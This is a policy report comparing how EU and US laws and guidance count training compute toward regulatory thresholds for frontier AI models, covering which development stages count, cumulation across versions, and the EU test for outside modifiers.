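# How Training-Compute Counting Rules Differ Between the EU and the United States, and the Prospects for a Common Method

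## What training compute is and which laws use it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to identify models that need special oversight. When a model's training compute exceeds a set level, called a compute threshold, its developer has duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times as high.

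Each threshold depends on a counting rule, which is the text in a law or official guidance that determines which operations count toward the total and how a developer may estimate them. These rules differ between jurisdictions, so the same model can have several lawful totals. Comparing the rules requires some knowledge of what the operations are and when they occur in a model's development.

### Operations, forward passes and backward passes

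Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication on numbers stored with a movable decimal point, which lets a chip handle very large and very small values in a fixed number of digits. Chips can also do some of the work in whole numbers, so the American texts refer to "integer or floating-point operations".

A FLOP total is a count of operations, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. The two are easy to mix up, even in specialist work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second". Under that definition, a threshold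 would measure how fast a computer runs, not how much training a model had received.

A language model is a network of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a forward pass, the model processes the tokens and predicts what comes next. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

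Training adds a backward pass. The software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then works back through the network layer by layer to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. Each layer requires two calculations, each about as large as the layer's forward calculation. The first carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and the second gives the correction for the layer's own parameters. The backward pass therefore takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. Applying the corrections adds very little computation.

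A finished model answers a user's question by running only forward passes, a process engineers call inference. Several stages of development also consist largely or wholly of inference, and much of the disagreement between counting rules concerns those stages.

### The stages of building a model

Developers first run experiments in which they train small models, or large ones briefly, to compare designs, data mixtures and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. They usually discard the weights from these runs, but what they learn shapes the final model.

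Many developers also generate synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces, such as rewritten web pages, worked mathematics problems, and computer code with tests. The generating model runs only forward passes, which take about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. A developer may discard much of the output after checking its quality, so generation can use far more operations than the size of the finished dataset suggests.

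Pre-training is the first large training run, and it builds the model's general abilities. The network learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of varied text, with a forward and a backward pass on every token.

Everything after pre-training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Each token requires the same arithmetic as in pre-training, but there are far fewer tokens.

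In reinforcement learning, the model first generates rollouts, which are attempts at a task. A scorer then grades them. The scorer may be a simple program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code, or it may be a reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. Finally, the training software adjusts the main model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward model is as large as the main model, each rollout token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate, 2 to score and 6 to learn from. If the developer also discards half of the rollouts after scoring them, generation and scoring use 8 FLOP per parameter for every token the model learns from, compared with 6 for training in the narrow sense, so more than half of the stage's computation is inference.

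Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger one. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, generating one token takes 20 FLOP per student parameter, and training the student on that token takes 6. Generating the token therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on it. This ratio excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which may or may not also belong in the total.

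A chip does the same arithmetic when it generates rollouts or synthetic text for training as when it answers a customer. Training and use can't be told apart from the hardware operations alone, so a law has to define which operations count as training.

Researchers have not settled on a convention that legislators could adopt. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and post-training. *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM that urges researchers to publish their totals, recommends the final training run as the primary figure. It acknowledges that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous, though harder. Leaving out post-training made little difference when it took only a small fraction of the operations,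 as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so estimates limited to pre-training now leave out more.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Training compute is estimated rather than counted one operation at a time. *Please Report Your Compute* describes two ways to estimate it, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware and the training time.

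The architectural formula follows from the two passes. For a dense transformer, the standard design for language models in which every parameter works on every token,

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens gives

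6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is just above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American one. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, mainly the operations that compare each token with earlier ones in a transformer, which grow with the length of the text. For mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of the network, N counts only the parameters active for a given token.

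The hardware formula starts from the machines:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second that the manufacturer specifies for one chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum which the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 3 million seconds (about 35 days) at 40 percent utilisation:

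10^4 × (3 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two methods agree here because of the numbers in the example, and they are less likely to agree with real inputs. If the same developer assumed 30 percent utilisation, the estimate would fall to 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, even though the model had not changed. The estimate also depends on which peak speed is used, because a chip works faster on shorter number formats. Using the 8-bit peak for a run in 16-bit numbers can make the estimate about twice as high as it should be, so *Please Report Your Compute* asks developers to state the format.

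According to the same article, the architectural method is generally more accurate, but the hardware method is often easier to use for complex designs. The article also reports that direct measurement can be wrong, because profilers, the software tools that record operations during a run, sometimes count too many and sometimes too few. These errors hardly matter for a model far from a threshold, but a developer near one needs to know which estimates the regulator accepts. EU guidance covers this in more detail than the US state laws do.

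### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators were drawn to compute because it is one of the few things a developer can know about a model before it exists. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together, a pattern known as scaling laws, and broader abilities tend to improve as well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a regulator can check the total afterwards against the bills of cloud providers, who already charge by chip-hours, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies because large training runs are expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million. An alternative is to test models directly for dangerous abilities. This comes closer to measuring the risk, but developers can do it reliably only after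 training, evaluators have no standard method, and failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Training compute is only a rough measure of capability. Specific abilities don't always improve steadily as compute increases. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, arithmetic scores stayed near zero in smaller models and rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but even if they are right, a regulator would struggle to predict from compute alone when a model will start getting answers right. Some post-training methods also reportedly improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers can also improve its performance without adding to the training total.

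Small specialised models can also be dangerous. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours and needed far less compute than a large language model.

The level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to also changes as methods improve. The article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held from October 2023, when 10^26 first appeared in a US legal text, to October 2026, a developer could then reach the same performance with about one sixteenth of the operations, or roughly 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU threshold. This is only an extrapolation, but it supports the article's conclusion that a threshold should be a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny, and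 that there should be a way to revise the number.

### The laws and bills

The American figure of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, along with a $100 million threshold for training cost, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that keeps the 10^26 figure and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, finds the two states' definitions of a frontier model nearly identical. Both define it as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

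New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has approved SB 315, which requires the outside evaluation that California and New York leave optional. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a trade-press report from November 2026, says the Illinois law will take effect at the start of 2027, alongside New York's.

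Congress has not yet enacted its own threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

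| Regime | Date | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Main consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 30 October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training plans, safety tests and protective measures |
| EU AI Act | Adopted 13 June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity |
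| Export rule on model weights (US Commerce Department) | January 2025 | Rescinded; the department announced this in May 2025 | 10^26 operations or more | Licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 15 days; a published safety framework for large developers |
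| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California, plus compulsory independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act (US, H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Pending bill, under revision | More than 10^26 operations | As introduced: a published safety framework and annual audit for large developers; assessment by licensed verifiers for very large ones |

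Crossing the compute threshold has different legal effects in the EU and the United States. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and to belong to the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in that class if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition of a covered model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however capable it is. A developer's duties then depend on its revenue. A company with revenue under $500 million that trains a frontier model must still produce a transparency report and incident reports under California and New York law, but it need not publish a safety framework. According to DWT, New York's developer duties do not apply to firms that only use, host or build on another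 company's model.

The laws also differ in who can change the threshold and how. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the state's threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms may allow smaller training runs to produce models with dangerous abilities.

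California and New York define a frontier developer to include one that has started to train a frontier model, so the law can apply before the developer has finished training any model. The EU Act's recitals also assume that providers can tell beforehand whether they will cross the compute threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. Developers therefore need a defensible estimate at the planning stage. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, advises them to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum, along with the model's classification and any exceptions they rely on.

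## Which development activities the legal texts count

The pipeline scope of a counting rule is the set of development stages whose operations count toward the total. The EU has the most detailed rule on scope, with a general principle, worked examples and a list of exclusions. California, New York and Illinois all use the same single sentence. Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold without listing any activities, and the export rule of January 2025 had a short definition.

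### Recital 111 and the EU guidelines

Article 51(2) of the AI Act bases its presumption on the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The article does not define training or name any of its stages. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which build on one of the Act's recitals.

Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recital 111 includes in the training-compute total the compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Because the list is not exhaustive, reinforcement learning used to enhance a model's capabilities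 before deployment also falls under the recital.

The guidelines do not bind developers, whom the Act calls providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission, which alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider that counts differently has to be ready to defend its method, possibly in court.

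Annex A.1 of the guidelines sets a general rule that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates always counts, including the forward and backward passes of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission chose a general rule with examples because it considered a complete list unworkable when methods vary so much and change so quickly.

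The recital covers activities intended to improve the model, while the annex covers only those that contributed to it, so the two differ on failed work. Suppose a developer generates a synthetic dataset as an experiment, finds it useless and deletes it. This activity fits the recital's wording because the developer intended to improve the model, but the annex excludes it.

Under the annex, a provider that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible should count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer had to generate them all to get those 10.

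Discarded samples can account for most of the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model, so a developer that keeps one token in ten uses about 20 FLOP per parameter for each token that reaches training.

The guidelines have no separate rule for data generated by another company's model. On a plain reading, a developer that buys text through a commercial service has to count the forward passes of the seller's model, even though it may not know how large that model is and would then have to approximate. Providers that notify the Commission of a model above the threshold should describe any approximations they made where they lacked precise information.

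The annex also counts the earlier training compute behind weights that a developer merges or reuses, which is a matter of cumulation.

### What the guidelines exclude, and why

The European Commission lists six examples of compute that providers need not count, and it may change the list as technology evolves. It gives reasons for only three of them.

| Excluded compute | The Commission's stated reason |
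|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | The data may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming | It does not enhance the model's capabilities |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation | It helps only through lessons that people learn |
| Training parent models used in distillation | None |
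| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions | None |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | None |

The reason for excluding public synthetic data makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web and can't tell which pages a model generated. It makes less sense for a developer that generates a dataset and then publishes it, since that developer knows where the data came from. The guidelines make no exception for this case, so on a literal reading, publishing a dataset removes the compute used to generate it from the developer's total. The guidelines also don't specify when the developer must publish the dataset, or whether a dataset behind a registration page is publicly accessible.

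Diagnostic work covers tests that measure a model without changing it, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The exclusion applies to "purely diagnostic processes", so it arguably stops applying when a developer turns the model's failures into new training examples. The testing has then contributed to the model's capabilities, and its compute would count toward the total under the general rule.

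The exclusion for exploratory research, such as small trial runs, depends on people learning from the results. This condition fits a researcher who studies them and chooses a better learning rate, but it less clearly fits an automated search that tries hundreds of settings and passes the best one directly to the main run. The guidelines do not address automated searches.

The same exclusion applies to synthetic data from failed experiments. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100, but if the experiment fails and the developer keeps no samples, it counts none of that compute. Providers therefore need records showing whether each discarded sample came from a batch that supplied training data or from an experiment that failed entirely.

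For distillation, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which they call the parent model, but do not mention the compute used to run it. If the teacher's outputs are private, running it is a form of synthetic data generation and should count toward the total. This interpretation is fairly secure because the general rule also covers compute that contributes to the student's capabilities.

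The exclusion applies whether or not the parent model "coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this would mean that a developer that trains a model further on that model's own outputs could leave out its original training, which would contradict the rule that direct parameter updates always count. It is more sensible to read the exclusion as meaning that the developer counts the original training once, as part of the model's own training, and does not add it again as the parent model's.

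The total excludes the compute used to train reward models and value functions (networks that predict how well an unfinished attempt will score). The guidelines do not mention the compute used to run these models during reinforcement learning. Under the general rule, scoring a rollout seems to count because the main model learns from the score. Generating the rollout also seems to count, either as private synthetic data or as a direct contribution to the model's capabilities.

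The exclusions for teachers and reward models are hard to reconcile with the general rule, since training either one contributes to what the final model can do. The reasons may be practical. One teacher can serve many students, so its training compute would otherwise appear in several totals, and a developer that uses another company's teacher may not know how much compute went into it. However, the Commission does not give these reasons, and a developer may know just as little about another company's model when using it to generate synthetic data, which the Commission does count.

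Activation recomputation saves memory during training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which take a great deal of memory to store, so developers can delete some of them and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, a third more arithmetic for the same training result. The exclusion of recomputation from the count prevents two otherwise identical models from having different totals because one developer had less memory.

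The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) when experience or technological change requires it. As of 1 May 2026, the official download page still offered only the version of 18 July 2025.

### The narrower count for models without systemic risk

The guidelines give a second, narrower definition of training compute for general-purpose models without systemic risk. It covers only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The broader, cumulative definition applies to models with systemic risk and to any model whose provider is checking whether it belongs in that class.

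The narrower definition matters at a lower threshold. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models have documentation and copyright duties and must publish a summary of training content. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that exceeds 10^23 FLOP but can do little except transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

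On a natural reading, the narrower definition excludes the generation of synthetic data, because writing a text does not itself change a model's parameters. A developer that uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^22 for generating private synthetic data would therefore remain below 10^23, although its cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23. The treatment of rollouts is less clear, because they must be generated before the model can learn from them, but the parameters are updated in a later step. The guidelines do not specify how directly an activity must contribute to the parameter update.

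The annex illustrates the 10^23 threshold with eight unnamed models. For six, the Commission multiplies parameters by training tokens. For the other two, it uses the chip-hours in the developers' published documentation. None of the eight calculations includes compute for data generation, which is consistent with the narrower definition.

The Commission does not explain why it uses two definitions, but it says it wanted simple conditions for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because many developers have to make that decision. A count limited to parameter updates serves that aim. A provider that might reach 10^25 FLOP still needs the cumulative count, so it has to track its private synthetic data even if it assumes that its model poses no systemic risk.

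### The sentence that three states share

Under *California SB 53* (2025), the compute counted toward the 10^26 threshold "shall include" compute used for "the original training run". It also includes compute used for any subsequent "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended version that takes effect in January 2027, has the same list. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted from SB 315. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The activity clauses differ only in how they refer back to the threshold.

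The state definitions of a frontier developer differ slightly. California and New York define one by the computing power it "has used, or intends to use", so planned operations expressly count. Illinois refers to a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model with the specified computing power, and omits the words about intention. Planned operations probably count there too, because the definition covers a developer that has only started training, but this is an interpretation of the text.

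The shared list clearly covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, reward models, exploratory experiments, evaluations or activation recomputation. The three laws also have no list of exclusions like the one in the EU guidelines. A developer has to rely on the general words for every stage outside the shared list.

Those words support two readings of synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating data falls outside the total because it comes before "the original training run" and does not modify an existing model. A regulator could reply that "shall include" sets a minimum, and that computing power used to generate training data counts as computing power used to train the model. The narrower reading, which excludes synthetic data generation, seems more natural. The EU recital had named synthetic data generation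 more than a year before California enacted SB 53, and California's legislature did not adopt the words, but this is weak evidence of what it intended.

Reinforcement learning is easier to interpret. The state laws count computing "for" this stage, which requires generating rollouts and scoring them, so the operations for both should count. The same wording could also cover training a reward model, since a developer trains one for use in reinforcement learning. The state total would then include compute that the EU guidelines expressly exclude. A narrower reading would limit reinforcement learning to work on the main model and treat the reward model as a separate product.

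The phrase "other material modifications" is also open to interpretation because none of the laws defines "material" for this purpose. The word "other" suggests that the legislatures considered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning material in themselves, while less familiar techniques must meet some standard of importance. A developer that merges two models or removes part of a network would have to decide whether the change is material. The laws separately require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify such a model. These requirements concern disclosure and do not define which operations count.

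The state wording does not fit distillation well, and it does not directly address whether the teacher's training counts toward the student's total. Training the student counts because it is an original training run. Training the teacher counts only if the teacher is a "preceding foundation model" that the developer modified. A student normally has its own weights, often in a smaller network, so it looks like a new model. On this reading, the student's total excludes the teacher's training, as in the EU.

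New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to fill some of these gaps. DWT notes that the department can adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the act, whereas California did not give comparable power to the agency overseeing its law.

### What the federal texts specified

Executive Order 14110 did not specify which operations counted as training. The state threshold mirrors the Order's, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes, but the states added a list of activities that count toward it.

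Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argued in a 2025 essay written with policy writers at Google DeepMind that the Order added pre-training compute to post-training compute but did not count synthetic data generation. The word "trained" supports the first claim, because it can cover every stage that changes a model's parameters. The second claim is more doubtful, because the Order did not explicitly exclude synthetic data.

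The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) was more specific. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091 to the export control list for the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to National Law Review's summary, the entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more "operations", a term that included the mathematical operations of pre-training and subsequent training. The summary does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or reward models.

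Under a note to the rule, foreign-produced weights in the new category remained subject to the rule after fine-tuning, quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) or other changes. The note concerned which weights needed a licence, and it did not add the operations used for quantisation to the training total.

The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Perkins Coie, a law firm, reports that it did control closed models made by training an open model further, if the additional training exceeded either 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a 25 percent limit. Developers of these models would have had to record the additional training separately and estimate the total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

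### How wide the scope should be

AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training. Such a rule is practical because pre-training is usually the largest single run, and an outsider can check its total by comparing the architectural and hardware estimates. Checking the compute used to generate synthetic data takes much more information, including how many samples the developer discarded. California's law also directs the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes, to favour definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify.

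Epoch AI estimates that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Since then, the growth of reinforcement learning has weakened the case for ignoring later stages of training.

Epoch AI's objection also covers student models, which are trained on the outputs of a teacher model. A student benefits from the compute used to train it, to train the teacher and to run the teacher to produce outputs. According to the essay, policies typically count only the student's own training. This is too broad for the EU rule, which appears to count running the teacher when its outputs are private. But the essay is right about the teacher's training, which the EU expressly excludes and the states do not mention.

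The essay's example is DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. It retained 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would therefore make it look far less capable than it was. Counting BERT's training as well would raise DistilBERT's total to at least 103 percent of BERT's, placing the slightly weaker model above the stronger one.

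If a student model's total included all of its teacher's training compute, even a very small student of a frontier model would cross the American threshold, as would every further student. If the total included none of it, a developer could produce a capable model with a low total. This undercount matters more under the state laws, which have no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate models below its threshold.

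The essay cites Microsoft's phi-4 as an example of synthetic data use. Generating its synthetic training data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training the model. The essay calls this a relatively extreme case because phi-4 used an unusually large share of synthetic data. Omitting this compute would understate phi-4's total, but by much less than omitting a large teacher model's training can understate its student's total.

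Some newer uses of models are difficult to classify even under the broad EU rule. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, used other models to create practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. Developers also use models to grade, filter and expand their datasets. These activities contribute to capabilities, so the EU's general rule should cover them. However, the Commission's only worked example is about a developer selecting the best from a set of samples, which is little help with an environment that a model may use thousands of times.

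A wider scope would not necessarily make the total a better guide to capability, because operations at different stages have very different effects. The essay compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of OpenAI's o1 that probably builds on it. Extra training in reasoning, which probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, helped raise the score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 48 to 77 percent. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high compute for longer before answering, but the example still shows why a plain sum can mislead. The essay concludes that researchers do not yet understand how the different uses of compute combine, and recommends better measures and direct evaluations alongside the total.

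Epoch AI uses a narrower rule in its own estimates, adding pre-training and post-training compute but leaving out other compute, such as that used for synthetic data generation. A model that Epoch AI estimates at slightly below 10^25 FLOP may therefore still exceed the EU threshold, because the EU total may include operations that Epoch AI leaves out.

### Comparison by stage

In the matrix, an asterisk marks an interpretation of general wording that does not name the stage. The entries for the export rule follow National Law Review's summary, and a dash means the summary does not mention the stage. The entries for synthetic data concern data used in training, since the EU treats failed experiments as exploratory work.

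| Stage | EU, test for systemic risk | EU, other models | California, New York and Illinois | Executive Order 14110 | 2025 export rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments | Excluded | Excluded* | Not addressed | Not addressed | – |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discards | Included | Excluded* | Not addressed | Not addressed | – |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded* | Not addressed | Not addressed | – |
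| Pre-training | Included | Included | Included | Included* | Included |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included | Included | Included* | Included* |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | Included | Included | Included | Included* | Included* |
| Reinforcement learning: generating and scoring rollouts | Included* | Not addressed | Included* | Not addressed | – |
| Training reward models | Excluded | Excluded* | Not addressed | Not addressed | – |
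| Running a teacher to produce private training data | Included* | Excluded* | Not addressed | Not addressed | – |
| Training a teacher | Excluded | Excluded* | Not addressed | Not addressed | – |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded | Excluded* | Not addressed | Not addressed | – |
| Activation recomputation | Excluded | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | – |

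## How the texts add up runs, versions and developers

Developers often keep training a model after its first release, sell the result under a new name, or build on weights that another company trained. A counting rule therefore has to specify which of these computations to add together. Adding compute across successive runs, versions or developers is called cumulation. The EU guidelines have separate provisions for further work by the original provider, reused weights and changes by outsiders, while the three state laws each cover all of these cases in one sentence.

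### Later versions from the same provider

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the foundational run that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf counts as part of the same model, even after release. The Commission chose this broad approach because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and weight merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

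A provider therefore can't restart the count by renaming a model. Suppose it releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning over the following year. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the EU threshold, although neither stage does alone. For this reason, the Commission expects a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. On a natural reading, a large pre-training run from scratch starts a new model with its own total.

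The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the total, even if the provider generated the data before pre-training and therefore before the model's lifecycle began. The lifecycle rule determines which model later work belongs to, and the annex to the guidelines determines which operations count.

The guidelines do not explain how to count versions that branch from one base. Suppose a provider pre-trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 6 × 10^23 each to make a coding version and a chat version. If both versions count as the same model, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the provider counts only the compute used to produce each version, each has 9.6 × 10^24 and stays below. The broad definition of a model supports the first method. The annex's general rule, which counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, arguably supports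 the second, because the compute used for the coding version did not contribute to the chat version's capabilities.

### Whether "prior to deployment" limits the count

The lifecycle rule does not fit easily with recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". On a strict reading of the recital, the count stops at first release, so the model in the first example stays at 8 × 10^24 FLOP however much reinforcement learning follows.

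There are two ways to reconcile the texts. The recital introduces its description with "includes", so the activities before deployment may be only examples of what counts. Alternatively, each new version has its own deployment, and the training behind it comes before that deployment. This second reading fits the recital's words well but is harder to reconcile with the Commission's view that all the versions are one model. On either reading, the reference to deployment still helps separate training from the computation a model performs when it answers customers.

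The texts are therefore in tension but do not directly conflict. Article 51(2) has no cut-off at release, and a recital can't add one. The Commission's position also makes practical sense, because a cut-off at first release would let a provider release an early version below the threshold and finish training afterwards. A provider could still argue for the strict reading before the Court of Justice.

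Under the state laws, a developer's own later training clearly adds to its total, because the laws count "any subsequent" fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification and don't mention deployment.

### Reused and merged weights

Under the EU guidelines, the Commission expects the provider to include the compute used to train any existing weights that go into a model. This applies when a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new model from existing weights instead of random numbers. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore gives a total of at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

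The guidelines do not address merged models that share a base model, although developers often average several fine-tuned copies of one base. If training the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning each of two copies took another 5 × 10^23, counting the base once gives 9 × 10^24, while counting it with each copy gives 1.7 × 10^25. Counting it once seems right, because the developer performed those operations only once.

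The rule on reused weights also doesn't depend on who trained them. When one company builds on another's model, however, the Commission first applies a separate test to decide whether the second company is a provider.

### The EU test for outside modifiers

Under the AI Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission borrowed an idea from its general guide to EU product rules, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may create a new product. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

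The test is relative because the same amount of additional data requires more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore treat equal amounts of retraining differently depending on the model's size. The Commission bases the one-third figure on an expectation that this much compute will produce a significant change, not on experiments, and acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it.

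If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's total training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use one third of the relevant threshold instead. That is one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

These substitutes can be much stricter than the ordinary test. If the original model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary threshold is one third of that, or 2 × 10^24, which is about 60 times the substitute that applies when the total is unknown. An original provider that keeps its figures secret may therefore make customers who modify its model more likely to become providers. However, the modifier must first try to estimate the total, which is often possible for an open model with a published parameter count and number of training tokens.

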